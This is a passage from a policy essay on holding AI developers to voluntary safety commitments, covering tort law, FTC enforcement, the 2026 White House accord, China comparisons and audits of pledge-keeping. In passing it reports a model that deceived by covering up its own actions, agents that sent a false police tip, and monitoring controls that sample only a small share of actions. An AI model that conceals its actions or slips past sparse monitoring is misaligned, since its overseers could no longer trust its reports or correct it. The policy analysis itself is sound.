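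Now suppose B and C each sign a promise that takes effect once two other developers have committed. A and C meet B's condition, and A and B meet C's, so both promises take effect. D then sees three careful rivals and joins. The risk falls to 17.0%, even though nobody's preferences have changed and E still does as it likes.

The number in the condition matters because if B and C had insisted on all five, E could have blocked the agreement by doing nothing. Some safety frameworks already make a pause depend on what competitors do, but unless such a clause specifies which competitors count and who will check, a company can use it as an excuse to carry on.

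Conditional promises work best in an assurance game. In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer would make the promise, wait for the others to slow down, and then break it. Someone must be able to punish developers that do this. American law already offers some ways to punish them, one of which can also apply to developers that promised nothing.

### How custom can bind a developer that signed nothing

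Negligence is the part of the law that makes people pay for injuries they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Courts have to decide what reasonable care means, and they look partly at what others in the same business do. A voluntary norm can therefore affect an outsider as follows:

1. Several leading developers start testing whether their models can help someone break into a hospital's computers, and publish their methods.
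2. Another developer, which has signed no code, releases a similar model without running the test.
3. A criminal uses the model to shut down a hospital, and the hospital sues the developer.
4. An expert tells the jury that other developers run the test. This suggests that the industry knew about the danger and that the test was practical and affordable.
5. The jury decides whether a reasonable developer would have run it.

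It never matters whether the defendant signed anything. The Cato Institute suggests that if a new laboratory refused to follow the White House accord, courts might come to treat the accord as "de facto law as a legal custom". It warns that this would take time, because someone has to bring the cases.

The best-known decision on custom is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugboats had no working radio receivers, missed a storm forecast, and lost the barges they were towing. Most tugs didn't carry radios, but Judge Learned Hand still held the owners liable, because a whole industry "may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device. Custom is therefore evidence of reasonable care, but the court decides what care was reasonable, and it can find a developer liable for doing what every other developer did. *Operational Agency* (2026) applies the case to AI and argues that a company with safety logs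 and risk assessments available has a duty to act on them.

Breaking with custom doesn't guarantee that a developer will lose in court, either. In *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, Hurwitz and Lu (2026) surveyed reported decisions about everything from ladders to medical devices and found that compliance with a standard almost never settles a case and non-compliance alone is rarely enough. Courts mostly treat standards as evidence, and much of the argument is about whether an expert has picked the right standard and applied it properly. The sample is fairly small, and Hurwitz and Lu disclose that they used ChatGPT for research and drafting, so the general pattern deserves more trust than any single detail.

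The threat of a lawsuit can still spread a practice quickly. Hurwitz and Lu give the example of X-rays, which Wilhelm Röntgen first demonstrated in 1895. Many doctors at first saw them as a toy. American courts began to admit X-ray pictures as evidence in 1897, and surgeons were soon advised to take them in difficult cases, if only to protect themselves.

This process has barely started for AI. Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, expects courts to assemble a standard of care from "a patchwork of sources", including industry practice, internal policies and voluntary frameworks. An early case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, concerned a teenager who died by suicide after becoming dependent on a chatbot. Fathom, an advocacy group, explains that the court allowed a negligence claim to proceed on the basis that the developer knew of the risks. The parties then settled, according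 to press reports from January 2026 that Hurwitz and Lu cite. Such settlements can lead companies to change their products, but they don't set precedents for later courts.

In another case, the family of Adam Raine, who also died by suicide, allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week to release a model before a rival. OpenAI answers that it tested the model thoroughly and took reasonable steps. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), looked for cases in which a developer claimed instead that nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's behaviour, and found none. A developer that defends itself by saying it was careful invites the court to compare its precautions with those of other careful companies.

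### Proof, causation and harms too large to pay for

Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, thinks negligence suits AI better than most scholars have assumed. But he acknowledges that it has limits, including the need to prove causation. The hospital must show that the missing test would have revealed the problem, and that the developer would then have fixed the model or held it back. Gabriel Weil, another law professor, thinks this will often be too hard with systems that nobody fully understands. He favours strict liability, under which the developer pays whether or not it was careless. Ramakrishnan replies that judges often relax the burden of proof. In a 1998 case, for example, a court held that if an act was negligent because it made a certain kind of accident more likely, and an accident of that kind happened, a jury could conclude that the act caused it.

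This solves only part of the problem. With an open-weight model, the hospital may be unable to show which model the criminal used, because a downloaded copy sends no record back to its developer. A company that runs its model on its own computers can keep such records, which may help someone sue it. The law therefore gives developers one reason to release a model's weights, the more dangerous option, although a jury might find the release itself negligent.

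Experts may also disagree about what good practice is. An article on Lawfare, a website about law and national security, points out that people have tried for years to define reasonable software development without agreeing. If AI developers are similarly divided, a careless one can probably find a respectable expert to defend it.

The largest harms raise another difficulty, because a company can't pay more than it has. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer worth $5 billion that could cause $200 billion of damage and can choose among three safety programmes. The last two columns below add the expected losses.

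| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Cost plus the developer's expected loss | Cost plus everyone's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2,010 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1,050 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

The public would want the comprehensive programme, but a developer that must pay for any disaster, careful or not, does best with the basic one. Negligence law can improve on this because it excuses a developer that took reasonable care. If courts accept the advanced programme as reasonable, a developer that adopts it spends $50 million and owes nothing after a disaster, which makes that programme the cheapest choice. Following a recognised best practice thus protects the company from ruin, and Ramakrishnan thinks company lawyers could use that argument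 to persuade their bosses.

He suggests that the rule also gives developers a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive programme. But on his figures, the incentive is too weak for a developer that cares only about money. Even if the comprehensive programme removed all the developer's liability, it would cost $200 million, compared with $60 million for running the basic programme and risking liability.

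Lawsuits can also discourage developers from looking for danger. Test results that reveal a risk help a victim prove that the company knew about it, and a jury may then award punitive damages on top of compensation. Lawsuits can discourage written safety policies too, because, according to Hurwitz and Lu, a company's departure from its own safety practice can count as evidence of negligence if the departure increased the risk.

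Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could change these incentives. The law could impose extra penalties on a developer, and make its directors personally liable, if it causes a catastrophe after leaving out a precaution that at least one comparable developer used and that might well have prevented the catastrophe. This would be the most direct way to turn one company's good practice into a standard for the rest. It might also tempt developers to agree quietly not to adopt the expensive precautions.

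He doubts such changes would be enough. In 2024 he argued in the Wall Street Journal that tort law was the best way to regulate AI for the time being. He now thinks dangerous capabilities are emerging and that developers need rules, and independent people to check on them, before harm occurs. A court can award a hospital full compensation for an outage, but after a pandemic there may be nobody left with enough money to pay.

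### When a broken promise is deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law in the United States, can act before an AI model hurts anyone. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits deceptive business practices. According to the International Center for Law & Economics, deception ordinarily requires a statement, omission or promise that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something material. "Material" means that it could affect what they choose to buy. If a developer says publicly that it tests every model for dangerous capabilities and then sells one it hasn't tested, the FTC can argue that the developer deceived its customers.

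*Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* (2023), published four days after the first White House pledges, argued that the FTC could enforce them. The agency has warned AI companies to keep their commitments to customers "regardless of how or where the commitment was made", according to MediaPost's *FTC Warns AI Companies To Keep Privacy Promises*. Sayyed (2026), in a comment to the FTC, agrees that AI is not exempt from Section 5. He cites recent actions over false claims about AI products, including one against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer".

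Those cases concerned what a product could do. Safety promises are harder to enforce, because the FTC would have to show that a consumer choosing a chatbot cared whether its developer had tested whether it would help with biological weapons. A hospital buying the same model might care a great deal. Many promises are also so vague that a breach would be hard to prove. The White House accord asks for "robust" internal controls. The Cato Institute asks who would decide whether a company's controls were robust, and worries that an administration could use such unclear terms to punish companies it disliked.

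The FTC may not want these cases, either. Its staff wrote in *AI and the Risk of Consumer Harm* (2025) that speculation about human extinction was "well beyond" the agency's immediate concerns. A policy statement it proposed in July 2026 focuses on whether companies mislead consumers about what their AI systems are designed to do, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The FTC also usually can't fine a company for a first deception under Section 5. It normally gets an order against repeating the conduct, and can seek penalties if the company breaks the order.

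The greatest weakness of holding developers to their promises is that it gives them a reason to promise less. A developer that promises nothing about safety can't break its word, so a cautious lawyer might advise it to say as little as possible. This approach also does little about a company that announces a weaker promise before acting on it. SB 53 removes part of the problem for the largest developers by requiring them to publish a safety framework and follow it. In this respect, the measures work better together than any one of them does alone.

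Another remedy is to give developers an incentive to join. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that companies which accept oversight by a private body be protected from tort claims over what users do with their models. The protection could be complete, or courts could presume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless victims proved otherwise. The paper acknowledges that some companies might refuse to join if the protection were too weak. But strong protection would take away victims' claims, which would remove much of the pressure that negligence law puts on careless companies.

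### Insurers, customers and public buyers

A contract can turn a voluntary code into a condition of doing business. Card networks, for example, impose their payment security standard on banks, and the banks impose it on shops, so a shop that wants to take cards has to follow the standard even if it had no say in writing it. A hospital could similarly require every AI supplier to publish a safety framework and submit to an audit. If a supplier then broke its framework, the hospital could cancel the contract or claim damages without having to prove negligence.

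An insurer can also ask a developer which tests it runs, charge more if the answer is unsatisfactory, or refuse to cover certain harms. A government can require companies bidding for its contracts to follow a code. Any of these measures could matter to a company such as DeepSeek if it wants to sell to large foreign customers.

Hurwitz and Lu describe how standards became "effectively mandatory" in older industries through contracts, insurance and public purchasing, which took decades for cars. They say AI still lacks a mature group of insurers and certifiers. Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability*, treat the availability and scope of insurance as an open question.

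This route is also likely to work better for ordinary accidents than for catastrophes. Insurers cap their payouts, so they have little reason to care about damage above the cap. They base premiums on past claims, and nobody has claims data on an AI-assisted pandemic. A developer that gives its model away may have no customers to impose terms on it, and a very rich developer can do without insurance.

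### Disclosure as evidence for later rules

Ziosi and colleagues describe a dilemma for legislators, who may lock in bad rules if they act too early and may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. Using SB 53 to collect evidence for better laws is a response to this dilemma, because a disclosure law lets a state act now and find out what stricter rules should contain. Before requiring a test, for instance, California would want to know whether the test finds real problems, how long it takes and how often developers ignore the result.

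One developer's disclosures can also help courts hold a more secretive developer responsible. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on negligence, predicts that developers will argue they could not have foreseen a harm because it came about in a new or obscure way. The article rejects this defence, which would be even harder to maintain if another developer had already published a report of a similar incident.

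But the companies that disclose most are likely to be the more careful ones. A regulator that relied on their reports would learn a lot about the developers with a 2% risk in the earlier example and very little about the one with 10%. Checks by public bodies would catch false reports, but to learn about developers that report nothing, a government would need to test their models itself or have the power to demand their records.

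## The case for leaving restraint to the companies

The Trump administration would leave most of the checking to the developers, and many founders and investors agree. They argue that companies know their systems better than any official does, and that rules written now will soon be out of date or will protect the biggest companies from competition. They add that a careless company already risks lawsuits and damage to its reputation, and that restricting American developers would let China take the lead in AI.

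Someone can favour leaving restraint to the companies without thinking AI is harmless. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser until early 2026, praised the companies for "accepting responsibility" for safe development, according to New York Times journalist Sanger (2026). Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president also prefers working with AI companies to regulating them. Some supporters stand to gain from this approach. An Associated Press story on KSL describes an October event in San Francisco where founders and funders said the hands-off approach would raise profits for companies building AI defence and security systems. The prospect of profit explains their enthusiasm but isn't evidence that the policy keeps anyone safe.

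### What the six companies signed

The fullest expression of this position is the White House accord of 29 September 2026. Its formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. President Trump signed it with leaders of five AI developers and a chipmaker: Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Greg Brockman (OpenAI), Elon Musk (xAI), Sundar Pichai (Google), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta) and Jensen Huang (Nvidia). It is only 308 words long, and The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes much of it. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of controls and audits:

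1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They should cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and stop models from hacking into or accessing other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problem.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether the controls work.
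4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The last three layers all check the first, and each company decides what the first contains. Suppose a company's controls look for hacking but scan only one in a thousand of a model's actions. An auditor who asks whether the controls are "operating as intended" could truthfully answer yes. To catch this, the auditor would have to ask whether the controls are good enough, and the accord gives no standard for that beyond the word "robust". The signatories agreed to meet regularly and develop standards, which could fill the gap.

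AI Central, a commentary newsletter, points out that the accord uses "should" throughout and has no penalties or deadlines. But the accord ends with a firmer statement, that the companies "are committed to doing this". This wording could matter if the FTC ever tried to treat a breach as deception, because saying that a company is committed to something looks much more like a promise than giving an opinion about what it should do. Trump said the accord was voluntary but "morally binding".

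Some press accounts make the accord sound stronger than it is. The Tribune's article, from the Indian news agency ANI, says the document "mandates" the layers. Sanger writes that the companies committed to embedding outside experts who could blow the whistle. The accord calls only for an auditor or evaluator, and a company could satisfy that with one who visits once a year. Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, and Anthropic and OpenAI took them on separately.

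Zuckerberg called the accord "a significant positive step" that should give people more confidence, in a post reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). But Senator Elizabeth Warren called it "a recipe for disaster", according to AI Central. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

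### The December deadlines

The White House set up a task force to follow up on the accord, and the task force had formally adopted its charter by mid-October, according to Gold's *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026). On 3 December, task force members met representatives of the six companies and agreed on dates. CNA reports the commitments in the White House statement, and *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes the commitment on technical controls more fully.

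| Date | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls that monitor the alignment of models |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for its controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance with the accord |

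Semafor wrote that the meeting "adds heft" to a nonbinding agreement, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). That seems right, because anyone can check whether a company has hired an auditor by a certain day, while people can disagree about what counts as "robust". But the second item is only a plan for controls, and the fourth is only an aim. In October, the Associated Press asked the White House how the administration would monitor the companies and did not get a direct answer.

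The dates also suggest that the accord may be making at least some companies do something new, which is more than its critics concede. AI Central claims that every signatory already had all four layers when it signed. If that were true, none of them would have needed until the end of the year to form a team and hire an auditor.

### Who knows enough to judge a model

The strongest part of the case is that developers know more about their models than officials do. A developer's engineers can see the training data, the logs and the failed experiments, while an official who wrote a list of tests in 2023 would have missed many of the ways models now misbehave. Companies also sometimes act on what they know. In September OpenAI shelved a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, although no law required it to. According to Sanger, the model had shown high levels of what the company calls deception, covering up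 its own actions.

But a company that knows about a danger doesn't always have enough reason to act on it. Sanger compares AI with medicines and aircraft, whose makers also know their products best but cannot approve them alone. The comparison with aircraft is imperfect, because the US aviation regulator has long delegated much of its checking to the manufacturers' own employees. Still, the regulator can take that work back, and no federal agency has a comparable power over AI models.

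Several people who have worked inside these arrangements doubt they are enough. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the White House pledges of 2023, told Sanger that the people who drafted them knew voluntary promises wouldn't suffice. That was why President Biden followed them with an executive order, which Trump later revoked. Buchanan, who has consulted for Anthropic and other AI firms, thinks AI's faster pace now makes the case for federal action clearer. David Robinson, who recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, told the Associated Press that the accord is "no substitute for hard law". Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, worries that companies can put pressure on the evaluators they hire.

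Steele's worry applies even more to the second layer than to the third, since an internal team works for the people it checks. In October, three OpenAI researchers said that the company had fired them, and that fear and unclear rules were holding back safety work there. OpenAI said the researchers had broken its policies on sensitive information. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, which is a problem for a system that relies on internal teams to speak up.

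Sanger stresses that developers discovered most of the agent incidents of summer 2026 only afterwards, but a regulator with less access might have found them even later. This suggests that someone outside the company needs to see what its engineers see. The administration seems partly to accept that need. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes a June executive order that told a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework for giving the government access to models for up to thirty days before release.

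### Rules that go out of date

The complaint that rules become outdated applies to California's law, which relies on a fixed threshold of 10^26 training operations. If engineers learn to build equally capable models with a tenth of the computation, a dangerous model could fall below the threshold. The legislature foresaw this and told a state department to review the definitions every year, but the department can only recommend changes.

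A private agreement can change faster than a law. The accord's signatories could agree on a new test at their next meeting, and the Cato Institute values that flexibility. But the signatories could drop a test just as quickly. Robinson said the time between generations of models "is measured in weeks". He was raising a concern about self-policing, but a defender of the accord could use the same fact to argue that no legislature can keep up.

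Both are partly right, because some rules go out of date faster than others. A statute that lists forty test questions may be useless in a year, but one that requires a developer to publish its tests, let an outsider repeat them and report serious incidents would probably last much longer, because it leaves the details to people who can revise them. The objection therefore applies to detailed rules but has little force against a duty to be open.

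### Do safety rules protect the biggest companies?

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek out regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A rule that every company can obey, but only large ones can easily afford, keeps new competitors out. According to AI Central, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has publicly described the leading AI laboratories' safety campaign as a strategy to build a moat, a barrier that protects a company from competitors.

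Suppose, for example, that audits, a safety team and the necessary reports cost any developer $20 million a year. A company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while a start-up with $100 million would spend 20%. The start-up might sell itself to a larger rival or never try to build a frontier model.

Lawmakers can avoid most of this by exempting small companies. California's heaviest duties start at $500 million in yearly revenue, so a start-up with $100 million is exempt from them, and for a company at the threshold the same $20 million is 4% of revenue. The moat argument is therefore fairly weak against existing state laws, though it would be strong against a licence that every developer had to obtain. The drawback of the exemption is that a small company can also build a dangerous model.

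A rule could help Anthropic's business and still prevent accidents, so the large developers' motives are a separate matter. If the laboratories wanted protection from competitors, the accord gave them little, because it puts no duty on anyone outside the six. AI Central suspects they were looking ahead to legislation. The accord allows that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and if Congress did so, the signatories would already comply while open-weight developers and smaller competitors would have to build the same structure from nothing. The Cato Institute, which likes the accord, shares some of this concern and notes that smaller companies had no say in rules that may later govern them.

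So the incumbent-advantage argument also counts against the accord. Anyone who takes it seriously should want smaller developers included when the signatories meet to set standards, and want to know what it would cost a newcomer to comply.

### Reputation, existing law and the developers who didn't sign

Trump said the companies are "really going to be policing each other". Rivals have a reason to expose one another's failures, and customers can leave, but this works only if people find out about a failure and can tell which company caused it. After Anthropic disclosed in October that its agents had sent a false tip to a police website, the White House told the Associated Press that notifying the government was "not optional" and called it a national security obligation. That position is hard to reconcile with leaving restraint to the companies. If reporting is an obligation, a law could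 specify what companies must report and when.

Existing law covers some careless conduct, and the FTC has opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and others over possible dangers to consumers. AI Central reports that the agency plans to demand documents and testimony from company executives. The investigation supports the view that the government can act without a new AI statute. However, Ferguson also sits on Trump's "Super Intelligence Force", which the president set up to keep the United States dominant in AI. He may therefore hesitate to bring a case that would slow a leading American developer.

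Neither reputation nor the accord does much to restrain a developer that never signed. The accord covers six companies, one of which, Nvidia, is better known for selling chips than for training models. It doesn't cover Mistral, DeepSeek or any laboratory that emerges next year. The defenders' best answer is that the other five signatories make most of the world's leading models, so covering them is a good start. That is true today, but it does little to protect against the kind of harm that a single careless developer can cause.

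Two of the signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic, have also endorsed a different view. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that in November they signed a declaration in Paris with eight other AI companies and six governments. The companies agreed to permit some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. The declaration's text, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), states that no state, company or international organisation can manage all these risks alone. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign. BetaKit notes that it isn't clear how anyone will enforce this declaration either.

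### Would binding rules hand the lead to China?

The argument from competition is that binding rules would slow American developers while Chinese developers carried on at full speed, that the American lead is small enough for the delay to matter, and that a world in which China leads would be more dangerous, or at least worse for the United States. Each of these claims could be wrong, and the one about Chinese developers carrying on at full speed is the easiest to check.

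Chinese developers have legal duties. Since August 2023, China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have applied to companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. Officials can order a provider that breaks the rules to suspend its service. Under a 2024 technical standard for the assessment, the provider keeps a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. China has also required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025.

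Chinese developers are regulated, and they face checks on launching a chatbot that have no federal equivalent in the United States. But most of the Chinese tests concern a model's answers, including whether they challenge the state, and are a poor guide to whether the model could help someone build a weapon. The 2023 measures also exempt models that a company develops without offering them to the mainland public. The measures can delay a product, but they don't set a danger level at which a developer must stop training.

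Chinese companies have also made voluntary promises. In December 2024, seventeen of them, including DeepSeek, signed safety commitments organised by a Chinese industry alliance. They promised, among other things, to set up safety teams, test their models by attacking them, and protect their data and infrastructure. The commitments resemble those of American companies, and outsiders have just as little power to enforce them. DeepSeek's lack of a safety framework is a reason to be cautious about relying on these promises.

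The argument from China is therefore a weak objection to binding rules in general, but a much stronger one to rules that would slow the training of frontier models, for which Chinese law has no real equivalent. How much a rule slows a developer depends on its design. Suppose a company needs 90 days to build each new model and relies on the previous one to help. A rule that made it wait 90 days before selling a model would delay every release by 90 days, but the delay wouldn't grow, because the company could build the next model in the meantime. If it also had to wait 90 days before using the model internally, each cycle would take 180 days, halving the rate of progress. Even with a 14-day wait on internal use, the cycle would take 104 days and the company would lose about 49 days of progress a year. These are upper limits, since engineers can do other useful work while they wait.

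Publishing a framework or reporting an incident would take far less time than any of these. Some precautions would even protect the American lead. Securing a model's trained parameters, for example, helps keep a rival from stealing them and getting the model without paying to train it.

Sacks says the accord is far better than waiting years for an international agreement that would probably never come. He has a point about the wait. Sanger recalls that the Biden administration needed about 18 months to get China to agree to one sentence saying that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. When President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the only concrete result on AI that Sanger reports was a plan for experts from both countries to start talking about safety steps. Xi said that AI should always remain "under human control", but his speech doesn't bind any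 developer.

Yet Sacks should compare the accord with domestic law. Congress could require audits and incident reports without waiting for China, and California and New York have already passed laws of that kind. The talks matter more for burdensome measures, such as limits on training, which neither country is likely to accept unless it can check that the other is doing the same.

### What to look for by mid-2027

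The first results will come soon. A company that has no auditor by 31 December, or whose board committee hasn't met by the end of January, will have missed a deadline it helped choose. One missed deadline with a good explanation wouldn't refute the case for self-regulation. But if several companies missed theirs and neither the White House nor their customers reacted, it would be hard to argue that reputation keeps them honest.

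Meeting the dates is a low bar, however. The best evidence for leaving restraint to the companies would be a case in which an auditor found a serious fault, the company delayed or withdrew a profitable model because of it, and enough detail was published for outsiders to confirm what happened. It would also help if a developer outside the six adopted the same controls because its customers asked for them. The most damaging evidence would be a serious incident at a company whose auditor had just approved its controls, particularly if a victim noticed before the company did.

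Six months without a disaster would be very weak evidence of how safe self-policing is. If it left a 10% chance of disaster each year, the chance of getting through six months safely would still be about 95%, compared with 99% if the yearly risk were 2%.

The claim that regulation gives China the lead can also be tested, because California's and the EU's laws are already in force and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. If these laws are having that effect, the large American developers should be able to name a model that a legal duty delayed for months and a Chinese competitor that used the time to catch up. If they can't name such a case by July, the claim will look wrong for duties of this kind, though it could still be right about a mandatory pause.

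## Whether developers keep promises that nobody enforces

The White House accord is too new to have much of a record, but developers have made public safety promises since 2023, and several groups have checked whether they kept them. Developers have mostly kept promises to do things that outsiders can see and that help sell a model. Their record looks worse on promises to do things that outsiders can't see. Several have also rewritten their most demanding promise, which was to stop if a model became too dangerous, so nobody will find out whether they would have kept the original.

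### The White House pledges of 2023

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all sixteen companies that signed the commitments (seven in July 2023, eight that September, and Apple in July 2024). They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the commitments' own wording. For example, the pledge to let outsiders report flaws became two questions: does the company offer rewards for finding flaws, and do the rewards cover its AI systems? A company earned a point for each "yes" supported by its own public documents up to the end of 2024.

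Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every question. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, or 75.6%, which is moderate agreement, since two people tossing coins would agree about half the time. The whole team settled the rest. The researchers blame much of the disagreement on vague pledges. It is unclear, for instance, what a company must do to keep a promise of "advancing privacy".

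The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, and Apple scored lowest with 13.3%. Every company reported what its models can do, which also helps to promote them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information about risks with the government.

The July 2023 signatories averaged 69.0% and the September ones 44.6%, though both groups had at least fifteen months to carry out their commitments. The six highest scorers were all early signatories that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the largest developers. The seventh early signatory, Inflection, isn't a member and scored only 36.7%, below the average for the late group. So the date of signing probably matters less than being a large company at the frontier, with staff to write safety documents and many people asking to read them.

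Companies did worst on protecting model weights. This commitment covers cybersecurity for unreleased weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which employees can access the weights. Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero, and only Anthropic described an insider-threat programme. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in their abstract and 22.9% in their results. The higher figure conflicts with their other results. No company earned all three points, so the five that scored above zero could have earned at most 10 of the 48 points, or 20.8%.

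A company that protected its weights but published no evidence of it scored zero, the same as a company that did nothing, so the scores don't show that eleven companies leave their weights unguarded. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, and a company has good reason to keep details of its defences private, since they could help thieves.

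Counting undocumented actions as failures can reverse the ranking of two companies. Suppose one company takes 24 of the 30 promised actions and documents half of them, while another takes 15 and documents them all. The first scores 40% and the second 50%, although the first kept nine more promises. The average of 53.3% therefore measures how much the companies have documented, and they may well have done more.

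Companies may also have done less than their scores suggest, because the researchers took company documents at face value and credited useful steps even if the company undid them elsewhere. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Companies averaged 92.2% on marking AI-generated audio and images, but half of them make no models that produce either and were counted as keeping the promise for that reason. The other eight averaged 83.9%, still the best result on any commitment.

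### What the Seoul signatories published

The Seoul commitments are easier to check in one respect, because they included a promise to publish a safety framework by February 2025. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the sixteen original signatories that month. Ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise, six received an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. Nvidia missed the deadline, but by December 2025 it was among the twelve developers that METR counted as having a policy.

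A published framework can still promise very little. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, many from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion ran from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment. The totals ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A framework that combined the best clause from the twelve on each criterion would score 54%, so impossible criteria don't fully explain the low scores. All twelve scored zero on promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators report.

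SaferAI, the group behind the study, helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third, so that result should be treated with some caution. The scores also measure companies' promises, and a company could write an excellent framework and ignore it. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual summary of test results, although its framework committed it to sharing such results.

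Vague language makes a broken promise hard to find. A company that says it "may" tell the police about a dangerous user keeps its word whether or not it calls them, but if it says it will tell them immediately, a single unreported case breaks that promise. Counting broken promises would therefore make the vaguer company look better, so audits of what companies do need to be read alongside audits of how their promises are worded.

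### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The July 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index covers safety practice more broadly. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence and a survey. The Future of Life Institute then averaged their grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4 (A). Anthropic received 2.66, a C+, and Mistral came last with 0.33. Since the winter edition, OpenAI fell from C+ to C and xAI from D to F, while Meta rose from D to D+. Companies did best on sharing information, where Anthropic earned a B+. None got above a D+ on existential safety, which concerns plans for keeping control of very powerful AI.

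The institute campaigns for strict regulation of AI, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that several panel members are well known for their worries about the technology. A less worried panel might have given Bs instead of Cs. But a strict panel can still rank companies fairly, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the grades.

Mistral also disputes the ranking. It told Axios that the index penalises open-weight developers, whose customers decide which safety controls to add. That could explain a low mark for built-in safeguards, but not why Mistral hadn't published a full safety framework, since Meta has also released open-weight models and has published one.

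Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer the institute's survey, and they have the four lowest scores. This is probably both because careless companies ignore surveys and because the reviewers had less evidence to give these four credit for. The grades alone can't show how much each reason contributes.

The audits agree on some companies and disagree on others:

| Company | Evidence of keeping the White House pledges (Wang and colleagues) | Strength of written framework (Stelling and colleagues) | Overall safety grade, July 2026 (Future of Life Institute) |
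|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% | 33% | C |
| Anthropic | 80.0% | 34% | C+ |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 76.7% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73.3% | 18% | Not graded |
| Meta | 66.7% | 21% | D+ |
| Amazon | 66.7% | 18% | Not graded |
| Nvidia | 50.0% | 16% | Not graded |
| Cohere | 43.4% | 8% | Not graded |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |

OpenAI and Anthropic lead on all three measures. Google does much better on what it has done than on what it has promised, partly because its framework uses a lot of optional wording. No single column shows how safe a company is.

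### Who gets an answer

The AI Elections Accord of February 2024 allows a different kind of check. Twenty-seven AI companies and social media platforms promised to limit deceptive AI content in that year's elections, and one of their eight pledges was to be open with the public. They had three chances to report what they had done. Senator Mark Warner, then chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to them in May, the accord's website invited updates in September, and the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, asked for them in December.

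According to the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), 85% of the companies gave the senator some information. Fewer than half reported to the accord's website, and only 12 of the 27 (44%) answered the institute. Companies probably answered the senator more often because he can call hearings and write laws. The timing may also have mattered, because by December the American election was over and most people had lost interest.

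The answers were uneven. Across the three rounds, companies that replied addressed about two thirds of their commitments on average. Google gave the senator verifiable details, including a €25 million contribution to a fact-checking fund. X told him that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation but gave no specific measures. The Brennan Center did not verify the companies' answers, so even the best ones show only what a company said it had done.

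### Anthropic's pledge to pause

None of these scorecards handles a rewritten promise well, because a company that changes its promise in time never breaks it.

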